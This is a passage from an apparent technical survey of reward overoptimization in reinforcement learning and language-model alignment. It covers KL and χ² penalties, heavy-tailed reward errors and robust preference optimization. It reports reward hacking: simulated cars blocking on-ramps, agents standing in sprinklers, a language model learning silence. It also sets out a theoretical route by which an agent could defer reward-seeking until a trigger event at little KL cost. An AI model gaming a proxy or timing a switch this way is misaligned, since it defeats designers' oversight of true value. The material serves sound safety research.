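With enough doubt, both rules spread probability evenly instead of returning to π0. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule does at least as well as maximin whenever the true reward ranks responses in the same order as the proxy. But in serious overoptimization, the proxy ranks some responses incorrectly. If D's true reward is −5, which δ = 10 allows, the regret policy's average reward is −3 and the maximin policy's is −0.5.

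They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on one reward model and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true value. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. The figures below are the highest improvements in the stand-in reward, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret, with smoothing and a changing budget | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard training method | 1.27 |
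| PPO, another standard method | 1.20 |
| Regret, simpler variant | 1.17 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 |
| Maximin | 0.79 |

Maximin did worst of the methods tested, which supports the complaint that it is too pessimistic. The evidence for regret is more mixed, since the simpler variant did worse than both standard methods. Reaching the peaks also requires measuring true value well enough to know when to stop. The best variant increased δ in proportion to the KL divergence from the original model, π0, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from π0.

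## The KL penalty as a defence against an adversarial reward

The quantilizer is the best policy against an opponent whose hidden losses have a fixed average under the base distribution. The KL penalty corresponds to a different opponent, who can alter the score of every action but is penalized for doing so. Maximizing the KL-penalized objective gives the best worst-case result against this opponent. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any proxy, including one whose errors look nothing like the opponent's alterations.

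### From the penalty to the adversary

Let Δ(a) be the amount that the adversary takes off the score of action a, with a negative Δ(a) raising the score. The Gibbs variational formula gives the highest possible value of E_π[f] − τ·KL(π‖π0) for any scores f. Putting Δ in place of f gives, for every policy π,

E_π[Δ] − τ·KL(π‖π0) ≤ τ·log E_π0[exp(Δ/τ)]

Call the right-hand side c(Δ), the price of the alteration. Rearranging gives

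τ·KL(π‖π0) ≥ E_π[Δ] − c(Δ)

The two sides are equal when Δ(a) = τ·log(π(a)/π0(a)). In that case π0(a)·exp(Δ(a)/τ) is simply π(a), so the expectation inside c(Δ) is 1 and the price is zero. What remains on the right, E_π[Δ], is τ·KL(π‖π0) by definition. The penalty is therefore the most that the adversary can take from the agent, net of the price. Subtracting it from the expected proxy gives

J(π) = min over Δ of { E_π[U − Δ] + c(Δ) }

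So maximizing J is a maximin problem. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a general version of this result for sequential decisions. It covers any objective that is concave in the policy's occupancy measure, so each convex penalty on the policy corresponds to an adversary with a particular penalty for changing the reward.

### The four actions against this adversary

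At τ = 1 the Gibbs policy multiplies the base probabilities of A, B, C and D by about 0.28, 0.76, 2.07 and 41.6. The logarithms of these ratios are −1.27, −0.27, 0.73 and 3.73, which are the amounts the adversary takes off. The scores 0, 1, 2 and 5 all become 1.27. The same thing happens at other values of τ, with a different common score:

| τ | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C | Change to D | Score of every action afterwards |
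|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.71 | +1.71 | +0.71 | −2.29 | 2.71 |
| 1 | +1.27 | +0.27 | −0.73 | −3.73 | 1.27 |
| 2 | +0.76 | −0.24 | −1.24 | −4.24 | 0.76 |

The agent is indifferent among the four actions, just as players in an equilibrium are indifferent among the moves they randomize over. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) confirms this in a small grid world in which an agent collects a reward and avoids water. The adversary lowers the reward for stepping towards the goal and raises the reward for stepping towards the water until the agent has no reason to prefer either.

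The penalized policy is also an ordinary optimal policy for the altered reward, which Husain and colleagues find striking. In the four-action example this property is weak, because the altered scores are all 1.27 and every policy is therefore optimal. An agent that always chose D would also get 1.27 against this particular alteration, but the adversary would then respond by taking 4.61 off D, which leaves 0.39. Only the Gibbs policy still gets 1.27 when the adversary responds to it.

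### Which errors the guarantee covers

Alterations with a price of zero or less are free to the adversary. They are the ones that satisfy

E_π0[exp(Δ/τ)] ≤ 1

If the true value V is U − Δ for any such Δ, a policy's expected true value is at least J(π). Brekelmans and colleagues call the set of these possible true rewards the robust set.

The average of Δ under π0 can't be positive, because the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. The adversary can therefore lower the scores of some actions only if it raises others, and the base distribution's true value must be at least its proxy score. Carey's condition for the quantilizer was looser in this respect, since it allowed the base distribution a hidden loss of k.

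Large overestimates must also be exponentially rare. If actions with total base probability p are all overrated by at least x, they contribute at least p·exp(x/τ) to the expectation. The expectation cannot exceed 1, so p can be at most exp(−x/τ). At τ = 1, people can choose actions overrated by 5 or more at most 0.67% of the time, and actions overrated by 10 or more at most 0.005% of the time. D has a base probability of 1%, so the set allows it to be overrated by at most 4.61.

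The set grows with τ. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the adversary can't lower any score, so the agent maximizes the proxy. As τ grows without limit, only the condition on the average remains. The adversary can then make D arbitrarily bad by making A slightly better, so the agent's best choice is to imitate the reference policy.

The main worry in the four-action example has been that D is overrated while the other scores are correct. This error is not in the set for any τ, because its average under π0 is positive. The agent still has a guarantee, but a weaker one. If D is really worth −5, the guarantee at τ = 1 falls by 5.40, from 1.27 to −4.13, which is well below the −1.48 that the Gibbs policy actually gets.

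### Entropy bonuses

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms add a bonus for the policy's entropy and use no base distribution. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that this objective also equals the policy's worst-case expected reward over a set of reward functions. With a bonus of weight 1, the worst-case reward for an action is U(a) − log π(a).

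In their two-action example, the rewards are 2 and 1, and the best policy chooses the first action 73% of the time. The worst-case rewards are then both 2.31. The supposed adversary has raised both rewards, because it subtracts the logarithm of each action's probability, which is never positive. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this to the missing base distribution. If the regularizer is instead a KL penalty relative to choosing each action half the time, the best policy is the same but both worst-case rewards are 1.62, so the adversary lowers the first reward and raises the second. Eysenbach and Levine had also concluded that more regularization might make a policy less robust, but with a base distribution in the formula, more regularization always enlarges the robust set.

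Eysenbach and Levine tested the theory on four simulated control tasks. Agents trained with and without the bonus both earned high ordinary rewards, but only those trained with it did well on the worst-case reward. This test is nearly circular, because training with the bonus maximizes exactly the expected value of U − log π. In a more informative test, a simulated robot had to put a peg in a hole, and the researchers searched for the most damaging displacement of the hole. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the agent trained with the bonus still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole. This shows robustness to a change in the environment rather than to an incorrect reward, since the agent's reward was correct throughout.

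### An adversary read off the penalty

The duality takes the penalty as given and computes the errors in the proxy that would make that penalty the right one. Designers who want to justify a penalty would normally work in the opposite direction, starting from what they know about the proxy's errors, describing the set of possible true rewards, and deriving the best rule for that set. Any convex penalty is the right one for some set of errors, so the duality is no evidence that the KL penalty suits a particular proxy.

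The same KL penalty can correspond to different sets of reward errors. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Derman, Geist and Mannor derived the same penalty from a smaller set of rewards with a different shape. Eysenbach and Levine's earlier *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) goes further and proves that, for any collection of rewards, some reward function makes the entropy-regularized policy a robust one. The proof takes a robust policy and uses the logarithm of its probabilities as the reward, so finding this reward requires solving the robust problem first.

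The same formula can also be derived without an adversary. Korbak and colleagues derive it as an approximation to Bayesian inference, with π0 as the prior, and others derive it by accounting for the resources that thinking uses.

The duality is still useful because it turns a vague practice into a testable claim about the proxy's errors. Designers could in principle sample actions from π0, measure how far the proxy overrates each one, and check whether the average of exp(Δ/τ) is at most 1. In practice, rare actions dominate that average. If the proxy overrates D by 10, D alone adds 220 to the average at τ = 1, but a modest sample can easily miss it, as with estimates of k.

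### When large errors are not rare enough

If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed under π0, the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so the average of exp(Δ/τ) is infinite for every τ. The adversary's penalty is then infinite, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence from π0 does not limit the expected proxy score when proxy scores under π0 are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. In that case, for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an expected proxy score above M and a KL divergence from π0 below ε.

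One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and leaves the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. This moves a probability of about c/t to scores above t, so the expected proxy reward rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

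The table compares a heavy tail, where p = 1/t³, with an exponential one, where p = exp(−t). In both cases c = 10.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | Proxy gain, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail | Proxy gain, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 | 10.0 | 10 |

A language model can carry out this construction one token at a time, because its reward depends only on the finished text. The theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value.

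The true value V hardly changes if its own tails are light. For instance, if V has a normal distribution with variance 1 under π0, a policy can change V's mean by at most √(2·KL), which is 0.02 in the bottom row of the table. The proxy reward rises by 15 with almost no improvement in V, but also with little harm, so a small KL divergence still protects the designers. That protection fails if V has a heavy lower tail, as it would if ordinary behaviour very occasionally led to enormous losses. The theorem then applies to the losses as well, so the expected loss can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence is tiny.

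The KL penalty works far better when tails are light and the error is independent of V. If U = V + X and X is independent of V, the Gibbs weight exp(U/τ) splits into exp(V/τ)·exp(X/τ). Provided both factors have finite averages, the policy favours high V exactly as much as it would without the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this setting, expected V grows without bound as τ approaches zero if V has no upper limit.

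### Whether training would find the bad policies

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but an agent may never reach them. With heavy-tailed scores, the penalized objective has no maximum for any τ, so it doesn't determine where training will end. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence is more likely to keep growing along with the proxy, and possibly V, than to shrink to zero.

They are more worried about a common variant in which engineers adjust τ to hold the KL divergence near a target. They imagine an agent that controls the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits are rarer under π0, so they use up more of the allowed divergence. Once the expected proxy is large, the agent loses less by giving up quality than by exploiting the proxy less often. The argument is informal, and they do not prove that V falls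 to its starting level.

Bounding the reward would remove the problem but can create another. If an agent trades shares and its true reward is profit, clipping the reward leaves the agent no incentive to limit a loss once it exceeds the clipping threshold.

### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores were roughly normal, as were Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

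Random samples provide little information about extreme scores, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama would produce it with a probability of about exp(−1340). A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward, whereas the theorem describes large gains in reward with little KL divergence. They did not search the whole space, so a better exploit may exist.

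Later work supports the finding with reservations. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also observe that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially for some experiments. They prove that a stricter divergence than KL limits the proxy gain for a common class of heavy tails, though this does not guarantee a gain in true value. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a standard model of extreme values nor checked that their estimates were stable.

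### Light tails with dependent errors

Overoptimization occurs even when tails are light. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the proxy's error is not independent of true value. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports an example of this dependence in real reward models. Correct answers to checkable problems score higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often vary more.

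This pattern is enough to make a KL-penalized agent overoptimize. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. The Gibbs policy gives correct answers 59% of the time at τ = 1, 38% at τ = 0.5 and 0.2% at τ = 0.25. Both score distributions have light tails, and the penalty helps only if the designers stop lowering τ in time.

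Optimization can reduce the true value when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak effect, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives an example of the strong effect in which the true value has an exponential distribution and the heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where the true value is smallest. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then drives the true value down to zero, its minimum. If the true value and the error are jointly normal and the true value varies more than the error, selection keeps raising the true value whatever their correlation. These results concern selection above a threshold, not a KL penalty, but the harm arises in both cases because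 extreme scores come from the worst options.

Positive guarantees for KL-penalized learning assume milder errors. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves that a learner does nearly as well as the best policy under the penalized objective if its model is wrong by a limited amount at each point and the noise is light-tailed. The paper leaves heavy-tailed errors as an open problem. Its theorem also judges the learner by the penalized objective, so it assumes that the penalty is the right one.

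### A base distribution learned by imitation

When π0 is a learned imitation of trusted behaviour, the KL penalty, like the quantilizer's cap, applies only relative to the model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* gives a short proof that a policy with a small KL divergence from the model need not have a small divergence from the people the model imitates. Suppose again that people never choose D, and that the model chooses it 1% of the time but is otherwise faithful. The divergence of people from the model, which training minimizes, is only 0.01. The Gibbs policy at τ = 1 has a divergence of 1.41 from the model but an infinite divergence from people.

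In that case the demonstrations contain no information about D. The penalty's protection against choosing D depends entirely on how low a probability the model assigns to it, and that probability reflects the model's lack of information about D rather than how people judge it.

Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell prove that an ideal imitator would assign surprisingly high probability to some very bad behaviour. The imitator considers every hypothesis about the demonstrator that a computer program can express, and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. For any hypothesis that fits the demonstrations and any event E that has never happened, there is a variant in which the demonstrator behaves as before until E occurs and pursues near-maximal reward from then on. If the variant's program is n bits longer, its prior weight is at least 2^(−n) times the original's.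 Both hypotheses make the same predictions until E occurs, so no amount of data from before E can lower that ratio.

An agent can therefore wait for E and then switch to the reward-seeking policy while adding at most n bits of KL divergence in total. If n is 20, that is about 14 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). This limit stays the same however long the agent goes on collecting the reward. The extra program is short when both the reward function and the event are simple to describe, and a rule such as "maximize the sum of the rewards" is very simple. More data helps only because more of the simple events will already have occurred, and the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

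KL divergence accumulated in the same way in the Mixtral experiment, where the agent played a teacher and learned to say nothing. The agent used most of its KL budget on its first few silent replies. After those, the base model also gave silence a high probability, so staying silent added little divergence. Lengthening the conversation without raising the total budget did not make silence less frequent, and at the larger budget it made silence more frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that engineers should monitor the total divergence, because the average per token can be small even when the behaviour has changed completely. They had first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it either failed to restrain the agent once it found a rewarding strategy or, when stronger, prevented it from learning one.

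The theorem is about an idealized learner that no computer can run, and real language models may give strange behaviour a lower or higher probability than that learner would. The experiment supports only part of the argument. Silence was simple, and the model did not give it a very low probability, but it was not simple *because* it maximized reward, and that is the step that makes the theorem alarming. There were also only three runs with the larger allowance and four with the smaller, and the researchers discarded one of those four because the agent had learned too little.

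Their pessimistic imitator, which asks for help when unsure, would restore the guarantee. With high probability, a policy's divergence from the demonstrator is no greater than its divergence from this imitator. Earlier work proved that the imitator's probability of asking, cubed and summed over all time, is finite, so that probability falls towards zero. But the agent will ask most often in unfamiliar situations, where designers would most want a capable agent to act alone.

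## Which penalty a stated doubt about the proxy calls for

To justify a penalty on the policy, designers need to start from what they know about the proxy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a penalty from the claim that the proxy correlates with the true value under ordinary behaviour.

### Proxies that correlate with the true value

Let u(a) be the proxy score of action a, standardized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π0, and let v(a) be the true value, standardized the same way. U is an *r-correlated proxy* if the average of u·v under π0 is r, where r > 0.

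One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true value is negative total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited. Human drivers hardly ever block ramps, so the correlation under the base policy π0 gives almost no information about the true value of doing so. Laidlaw and colleagues call it *reward hacking* when a policy optimized for a correlated proxy has a lower true value than the base policy.

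### Deriving a χ² penalty

Let L(a) = π(a)/π0(a) be the factor by which a policy changes an action's probability. The χ² divergence is the variance of L under π0, or E_π0[(L − 1)²]. Both u and v average zero under π0, so

E_π[u − r·v] = E_π0[(L − 1)·(u − r·v)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of L − 1 is χ². The average square of u − r·v is 1 − 2r² + r², or 1 − r². Rearranging gives

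E_π[v] ≥ (E_π[u] − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

The left-hand side is the improvement in true value over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of V under π0. To raise the guarantee, the agent should maximize the proxy minus a multiple of √χ² that shrinks as the correlation gets stronger.

In sequential problems, the same proof works with occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing changes in action probabilities alone can't give such a guarantee, because a small change in behaviour in one state can lead to very different states later. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

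### The exact worst case

This bound is valid but loose. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve the maximin problem exactly, for an adversary who may choose any true value that has correlation r with the proxy. They use Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter route. Write

v = r·u + √(1 − r²)·e

where e has mean 0 and variance 1 under π0 and is uncorrelated with u. The first term contributes r·E_π[u] to the improvement, whatever the adversary does. The adversary controls only e, and does most damage by setting it against the part of L that is not linear in u. That part has variance χ² − E_π[u]², so the worst-case improvement is

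r·E_π[u] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E_π[u]²)

This objective leaves some departures from π0 unpenalized. If L = 1 + m·u for some number m, then χ² and E_π[u]² both equal m², and the penalty is zero. The improvement is then exactly r·m for every true value in the set, so the agent can optimize the proxy up to a point without the adversary being able to reduce the improvement.

### How hard to optimize the four actions

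In the four-action example, the proxy has a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.79 under π0. The agent can increase m until the probability of A reaches zero, which gives the policy (0, 0.57, 0.34, 0.09). Each action's ratio is then its score divided by 0.53, and the guaranteed improvement is 1.5 times r.

| Policy | Guaranteed improvement, r = 0.5 | Guaranteed improvement, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
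| Base distribution | 0 | 0 |
| Linear ratios (0, 0.57, 0.34, 0.09) | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Gibbs, τ = 2 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Gibbs, τ = 1 | −1.32 | 1.10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | −0.62 | 1.13 |
| C with probability 0.57, D with 0.43 | −0.84 | 1.82 |
| Always D | −4.28 | 1.50 |

At r = 0.5, always choosing D could lower the true value by 4.3 standard deviations. At r = 0.9, always choosing D guarantees a gain of 1.5 standard deviations, although a mixture of C and D guarantees more.

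The policy with linear ratios is the best one for every r between zero and about 0.82, so a designer can choose it without knowing whether the correlation is 0.2 or 0.7. At 0.82 the best policy jumps to choosing C 69% of the time and D 31%. The share of D then rises with r, and above about 0.93 the agent should simply maximize the proxy. Overestimating r in this upper range is harmful, because the mixture that is best at r = 0.9 has a guarantee of −0.84 if r is really 0.5.

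Maximizing the looser Cauchy–Schwarz bound leads to nearly the same behaviour. At r = 0.5 the maximizer is (0, 0.52, 0.37, 0.11), though the bound guarantees an improvement of only 0.42.

### Tests against the KL penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on five tasks, including the traffic simulation. In the second, an agent set lockdown rules in a pandemic, with a proxy that ignored political cost. In the third, it gave insulin to simulated diabetics, with a proxy that emphasized the cost of treatment. In the fourth, it watered tomatoes, with a proxy that also rewarded standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looked watered. The fifth task was to train a language model on a small reward model, with a larger one as the true value. The table gives the median true value over five runs.

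| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

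Optimizing without a penalty was much worse than imitation on every task. In the insulin task, nearly all the gain came from penalizing occupancy instead of actions, and the choice between χ² and KL mattered little. χ² was clearly better in the tomato task, but its advantage of 0.13 for the language model was smaller than the spread between the KL runs. In the pandemic task, KL did slightly better than χ² when the penalty applied only to which states the agent visited. The researchers chose each penalty's coefficient using the true value, which designers normally can't see, although χ² worked over a wider range of coefficients.

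Liu and colleagues compared this method with their exact objective on the same tasks. They report worst-case values relative to the base policy, in standard deviations, at the value of r they used in training.

| Task | True value, base | True value, √χ² penalty | True value, exact objective | Worst case, √χ² penalty | Worst case, exact objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
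| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The exact objective gave a better worst case on all five tasks and a lower true value on three. But every worst case in the table is negative, and the base policy's is zero by definition. A perfect solver would never have a negative worst case, so training did not solve the optimization problem, and by the maximin criterion the agents should have stayed with the base policy.

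Knowing more about V helps. In a variant for the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown, non-negative weights. Against such rewards, agents trained under this assumption had worst-case values of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. These fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the true reward included a feature that the designers had left out.

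### Errors in a learned reward

A different doubt leads to the same divergence. Suppose designers learn U from data sampled from π0, and its root-mean-square error there is ε. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again, the average size of the error under another policy is at most

ε·√(1 + χ²)

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for rewards learned from comparisons, which reveal only differences in reward between responses. χ² therefore measures how far accuracy under π0 carries over to a new policy.

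The KL divergence from the base policy does not bound the proxy's expected error. If ε, the proxy's root-mean-square error under the base policy, is 0.01, the proxy can be wrong by 10 on an action with a base probability of one in a million. A policy that takes this action 10% of the time has an expected error of up to 1. If the base probability is one in a trillion, the expected error can reach 1,000. The KL divergence rises only from 1.06 to 2.44, while √χ² rises a thousandfold, as the maximum expected error does.

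The coefficient τ on the penalty controls a trade-off between bias and overoptimization. *Bias* is the value the agent gives up because the penalty keeps it away from a good policy, and it is roughly τ times that policy's χ² divergence. The cost of overoptimization is the value it loses by trusting errors in the reward. With a χ² penalty, the error that the penalty fails to cover is at most

ε·√(1 + χ²) − τ·χ² ≤ ε + ε²/(4τ)

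however far the agent moves from π0. A KL penalty sets no such limit.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that has four possible responses. The model gives a familiar response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but the designers don't know which is which. The fourth response is also worth 0. With 10,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then rank the two in the wrong order.

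If that happens, an agent with a KL penalty of τ = 0.05 chooses the worthless rare response 69% of the time, and its expected value is 0.34 below that of the familiar response. The best τ, about 0.11, reduces the shortfall to 0.01. With a χ² penalty, the shortfall is below 0.007 for every coefficient from 0.001 to 0.125. So in this example a well-tuned KL penalty is adequate, but the χ² penalty is better and much easier to tune. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which the KL penalty fails at every τ.

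Their algorithm changes one line of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats τ·log L as the reward of a response. Their version uses τ·(L + log L), which corresponds to penalizing χ² and KL together. If rewards range from 0 to R, no response becomes more than about 1 + R/τ times as likely as before, whereas with KL alone the factor can reach exp(R/τ). They prove that the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy depends on that policy's χ² divergence from π0. For ordinary DPO, the number depends on the largest divergence of any policy the model could represent.

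### Doubt about rewards, data and the world

*Distributionally robust optimization* chooses the option with the best worst-case expected result over a set of probability distributions, usually all those within some distance of a reference distribution. The same mathematics can represent doubt about the reward function, the data behind it, or the state of the world, and each kind of doubt calls for different behaviour.

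Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply it to preference data. A model's users may have different preferences from the people who supplied its training data, so they minimize DPO's loss under the worst distribution of comparisons near the observed one. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2, but the designers think the share among users could be as low as 40%. Always giving answer 1 could then please as few as 40% of users, while giving each answer half the time pleases 50% on average, whatever the share. This is a reason to randomize towards an even split, rather than towards π0.

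Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters on preferences generated by one reward model and evaluated them on different objectives. Ordinary DPO's performance dropped under this shift, and their robust versions of DPO consistently did better.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) separates three kinds of shift: in the mix of user groups, in the prompts, and in the preference labels. Doubt about the labels leads to a simple penalty on the *margin*, m, which is the difference between the rewards that DPO assigns to the preferred and rejected responses. DPO's loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), keeps falling as m grows. If a label may be wrong with probability up to δ, the worst-case loss for a positive margin is higher by δ·m. This worst-case loss is lowest at m = log((1 − δ)/δ), or about 2.2 for δ = 0.1, and rises if the margin grows further. In experiments, the full method matched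 or beat ordinary DPO and earlier robust versions across several kinds of shift.

These methods protect against having sampled the wrong people or recorded some labels wrongly. If nearly all annotators reward flattery, a small uncertainty set around their judgements will contain only distributions in which annotators reward flattery.

The third kind of doubt concerns the state of the world. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed the *multiplier criterion* for an agent that has a probability model P but does not fully trust it. An imaginary opponent, "nature", replaces P with a worse distribution Q and pays θ times the KL divergence of Q from P. By the Gibbs variational formula, an action's value is then

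−θ·log E_P[exp(−V/θ)]

Suppose the agent's model gives D a 95% chance of being worth 5 and a 5% chance of being worth −20, so D's expected value is 3.75. At θ = 10, nature raises the chance of the bad outcome to 39%, and D's value under the criterion falls to 0.56. C is worth 2 either way, so the agent always chooses C at this θ and always chooses D when θ is above about 15.

This resembles the KL penalty on a policy, but the KL divergence here measures nature's departure from the agent's model of the world. The criterion does not use the base distribution π0, and a larger coefficient makes the agent *less* cautious. The agent's choice is also deterministic if nature responds to the action the agent actually takes. If nature had to commit before the agent's random draw, a mixture could do better, with a value of 2.38 when the agent chooses D 38% of the time. Even then, the agent would be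 hedging between C and D and would have no reason to imitate anyone. The multiplier criterion therefore does not justify a KL penalty on the agent's policy.

### Where r comes from

The χ² guarantee requires a value for r, and Liu and colleagues concede that nobody has a principled way to choose one. They trained agents at values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value with the best worst-case result. But r describes the proxy, and the value with the best worst-case result may not be the correct one. The choice also mattered far more in their experiments than in the four-action example. In the traffic experiment, only the agents trained at 0.3 and 0.4 did better than the base policy.

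They suggest measuring r instead, by finding the true values of a sample of ordinary actions and computing a confidence interval for the correlation. An estimate of 0.5 from 100 actions would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.63. But the usual formula for this interval assumes roughly normal data, and rare actions can dominate a correlation. Suppose D is really worth −5 and the other three scores are right. The correlation is then 0.27, but a sample of 100 actions can easily miss D, as with estimates of k. U and V would agree perfectly in that sample, so the designers would put r at 1 and let the agent choose D every time. The policy with linear ratios would instead have raised the expected true value from 0.43 to 0.77. If D is worth less than about −9, the correlation is negative, and even that policy does harm.

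As with the quantilizer, there is no guarantee for a policy that takes actions π0 never takes. Liu and colleagues left such cases out of their worst-case figures and reported their frequency separately. In traffic, the agent with the √χ² penalty spent about 0.04% of its time in situations that the base policy never reached, while Liu and colleagues' agent spent none. They detected no such situations in the pandemic and insulin tasks, but suspect that the network they used to estimate probability ratios may have missed some. Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that if the only way to improve on the base policy is to do something it never does, no policy that satisfies the theorem's conditions can improve on it.

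## Stopping early before the proxy and the true value part

Designers can also limit optimization without a penalty, by ending training before the true value V starts to fall. If they can't observe V, they have to decide when to stop using the proxy U alone. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the geometry of policies in a Markov decision process, assuming that designers can bound how much U and V differ in direction.

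### Why optimization changes direction

Expected return is linear on the polytope of occupancy measures, so for each reward function it rises fastest in one direction across the polytope. To find that direction, we project out the part of the reward that no policy can affect, such as a constant bonus for every action. Let MU and MV be the projections of U and V. The angle between them is zero exactly when U and V rank all policies in the same order. If the angle is less than 90°, a step straight along MU also raises V.

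Steepest ascent moves in the available direction that raises U fastest. From a policy that gives every action some probability, it moves straight along MU until some action's probability reaches zero, which puts it on a face of the polytope. Continuing straight would make that probability negative, so the path turns and follows the face. V rises until this turn but does not necessarily rise after it.

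In a two-dimensional example, an agent has two actions in each of two states and visits the states equally often whatever it does. Let x and y be the probabilities of the first action in the two states, so the policies fill a square. Up to a common scale, the proxy return is 2x + y and the true return is 2x − y. The angle between the directions in which these returns increase fastest is 53°.

| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
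|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Turn | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The path runs up and to the right until it meets the right-hand side of the square, then follows that side up to the corner. The true return rises along the first stretch because the gain from x outweighs the loss from y. It then falls along the side, where only y increases.

A turn can lower V only if the angle between U and V is larger than the angle between U and the perpendicular to the face. In the square, these angles are 53° and 27°. Later turns are riskier because the gain in U per unit of distance never increases along the path. If a later stretch were steeper than the one before it, a straight shortcut to its end would also have been steeper than the earlier stretch. Steepest ascent would have taken that shortcut, which must exist because the polytope is convex.

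### How often true reward falls

To see how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments. These included gridworlds, in which an agent moves between squares, "cliff" versions in which it can slip off an edge, environments with random transitions between states, and branching trees of choices. For each environment they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending in increasing amounts of the other.

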